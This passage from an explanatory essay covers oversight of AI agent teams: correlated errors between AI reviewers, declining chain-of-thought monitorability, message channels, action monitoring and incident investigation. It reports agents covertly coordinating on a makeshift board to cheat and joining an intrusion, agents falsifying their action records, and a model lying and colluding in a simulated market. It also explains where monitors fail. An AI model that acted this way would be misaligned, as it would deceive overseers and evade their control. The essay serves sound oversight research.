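$$\text{missed errors} = q \times a$$

A reviewer that is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the author, and picks wrong options at random would miss about 3% of the author's errors. If the two find the same questions hard, $q$ might be 50%, and with $a$ at 60% the reviewer would miss 30%. For a copy of the author, both values might be near 90%, and it would miss about 80%. The example shows how quickly review becomes less useful as the models become more alike, though only the 60% was measured.

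Using another company's model helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on one set of questions. On another set, the difference was 7 points. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

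These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also agree on them more often than chance predicts. A mistake in the answer key would also raise the figures, because two good models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similarity affects a model that grades others. They started from a simple measure of similarity:

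$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time should match on 82% of questions by chance ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). If they match on 91%, $k$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answers the models chose and how confident they were.

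Nine models then graded the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the grader, the higher its grade, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models resemble accurate graders. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

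Earlier studies, including one by Panickssery and colleagues, had found that models favour their own output. Shared mistakes can produce this favouritism without anything like loyalty, because a grader with no answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and grading exam answers isn't the same as reviewing an agent's actions. A copy can also be a useful reviewer if it has different information or a reliable way to check, as in the Fermat project. Anderson recommends that the monitor always be a different model from the agent it watches, ideally from a different family. That seems sensible, as long as nobody treats agreement between the two as two independent opinions.

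### Reasoning that nobody writes down

An agent's visible reasoning often reveals information that its actions don't. In July, investigators could see from this reasoning why agents had joined the intrusion. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call visible reasoning a unique opportunity for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, because people or other models can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warn that the safeguard is imperfect and may be fragile, depending on how developers build future models.

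Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. One test measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

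The newer model has less need to write out its steps, as a good mathematician has less need for scrap paper, so writing less doesn't mean that it is hiding anything. But people who rely on the written steps will see less of how it reached its answer. Long projects should still require some writing, because 40 minutes of a student's work is little compared with what agents do in a day.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing when they are better at predicting text or have certain design changes. Developers want both for other reasons. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, although they measured this only indirectly.

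According to AISI, some experts expect future models to reason entirely in their internal state, which would remove one of the best sources of oversight, while others doubt this will happen. AISI considers most current oversight methods effective on today's systems, but doesn't think newer methods are ready to replace them.

### Why a team can be easier to inspect

A team of agents can be easier to oversee than a single model of equal ability. If one model plans a project, does the work and checks the result, much of the information may never leave its internal state. When a thousand agents share the work, they have to tell each other what they have found and what remains to be done. If they use plain language, people can read their messages too.

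The July investigation supports this to some extent. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed complicated projects by tracing messages from the agents that wrote them to those that read them. The messages sometimes showed who proposed an idea, who objected and who went ahead anyway. A single agent making the same decisions might have left fewer traces.

But agents write for each other, and the investigators found many messages hard to interpret without the surrounding transcript. Anderson expects this to get worse if developers train agents to cooperate within a limited number of tokens, because short messages save tokens even when people can't understand them. Developers could instead require messages that people can follow, though this would make the team somewhat slower. So far, passing internal states mainly saves time, but if agents became much better at it, developers would give up more by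 requiring readable messages.

### Approved channels

A simple precaution is to give agents one approved place to communicate, so that people know where to look. Google's programming tool Antigravity can run a "swarm", which the company's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes as named agents that split up a task and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work. The board is much like the one OpenAI's agents built, except that the user asked for it and knows it exists.

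Providing a channel doesn't stop agents from looking for others, especially when the official one is missing, as it sometimes was in OpenAI's training. OpenAI cleared the agents' first board without realizing what it was, according to Anderson, and the agents eventually set it up again. The July agents also exchanged some information elsewhere, although Wijk and colleagues think it was only a small share.

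Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, reports that OpenAI plans to use new training environments to teach its models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels. This training would have been useful in July, when agents accepted assignments from unknown senders.

Too much distrust also causes problems, so an agent has to be able to reject a bad instruction without treating every other agent as an opponent. In the CooperBench experiments, pairs of agents often failed because one ignored what the other had told it. Anderson also describes how Anthropic tried to train Claude to be more resistant to hostile agents. Claude then began to lie, form illegal cartels and refuse refunds in a simulated business competition. Anthropic blamed the combination of this training and some business-specific training,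 and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out.

### Checking each action

Anthropic took a stricter approach in the thousand-agent Fermat run. Software checked each command and file edit in advance, a second monitor separately reviewed all the team's actions, and all the agents' traffic passed through one gateway. Martin and colleagues say that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents.

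Checking actions works even if the agents' messages are hard to understand, and it keeps up with the agents because software does the first check. But people may struggle to review all the alarms. If each of the thousand agents took 1,000 actions and the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000, there would be 1,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, they would take 83 hours to review. The whole run lasted less than 29 hours, so three people would have to work without a break to keep up.

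Proving a theorem is also an unusually easy job to isolate. Agents that book travel or do market research need the internet, and they constantly take actions that are fine in one context and harmful in another. The experts AISI interviewed disagree about whether monitoring and blocking actions will be enough to prevent harm, or developers also need stronger evidence that the model itself is safe. Checking actions one at a time would also miss a harmful plan whose steps are each harmless, as in the spying campaign.

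### Names, records and outside investigators

Investigators need to know which agent did what, and when, to work out what a group did. In July, any agent could post under any name, and the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. Wijk and colleagues therefore estimated when each action had happened and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. They also looked for the action that had produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages. The results suggested that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

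In at least 96 transcripts, agents had also falsified part of the record of their actions. The investigators found only small and obvious tests, but they can't rule out other cases. Much of this detective work would have been unnecessary if each agent had had a fixed identity and a timestamped log of its actions that it couldn't change, though there would have been just as much to read.

METR wants AI companies to log serious incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or at least review the investigations. According to The Decoder, the proposal says investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

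Wijk and colleagues had much less than this. They couldn't run the main model, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI did give them more data when they asked. They had about 285 transcripts for their first two visits. For the third they received roughly 1,200, which led them to revise and expand the report considerably. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced how they handled the drafting and redactions. Investigators would have less reason to worry about this if companies had to let them in.

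### What existing rules cover

Competition law already covers some exchanges between agents. If rival companies' agents agreed on minimum prices in a private channel, as the sellers in Anthropic's experiment did, the companies could be charged with price fixing. But matching a competitor's public prices without an agreement is generally legal, even though agents that do this quickly and exactly could leave customers just as badly off.

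The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and allow human oversight. These requirements would help with agents too, but the Act includes no method for combining the logs of a thousand of them. The EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific, listing collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider when they assess serious risks.

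Agent2Agent, a technical standard Google introduced in 2025, sets out how agents from different companies describe what they can do and send each other tasks and messages. A common format should make the messages easier to record, but the standard doesn't require anyone to read them.

Liability rules also depend on someone being able to establish what happened. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't make AI more capable if doing so makes it harder for people to scrutinise.

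### Rules for the group or safety in each model

Some researchers think it is a mistake to concentrate on making each model safe. Anderson quotes a warning by Hammond and colleagues (2025) that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping agents in controlled markets with human oversight, reputations, and records that auditors can check.

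Evans and colleagues go furthest, because they don't think today's main training method, in which people reward or correct a model's answers, can work for billions of agents. They compare it to a parent correcting a child. They argue that human societies rely on institutions with well-defined roles rather than on everyone being virtuous. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury do, whoever fills the roles. They propose that AI systems with different values check each other, with people also taking part. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination.

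Research on correlated errors points to a problem with this plan. If the department's AI and the company's AI make the same mistakes, an audit may miss what it should find, even if the two AIs have different instructions and owners. People in opposing roles in a court at least have different lives and educations.

Institutions also help a group pursue whatever aim it already has. The July agents' vetoes and mailboxes made them better at the wrong task. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Models that reported an impossible task and stopped would hardly have needed rules for the group, so what happened in July was largely a failure to make the individual models safe.

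The spying campaign was different, because an agent that saw only its own harmless task had little reason to refuse. Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents may not accept correction even if each agent in it does. But he notes that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who studied how bad ideas spread between agents, found the risk easy to reduce for now. Better training should help most when an agent can tell from its own work that something is wrong. Otherwise, someone has to look at the group as a whole.
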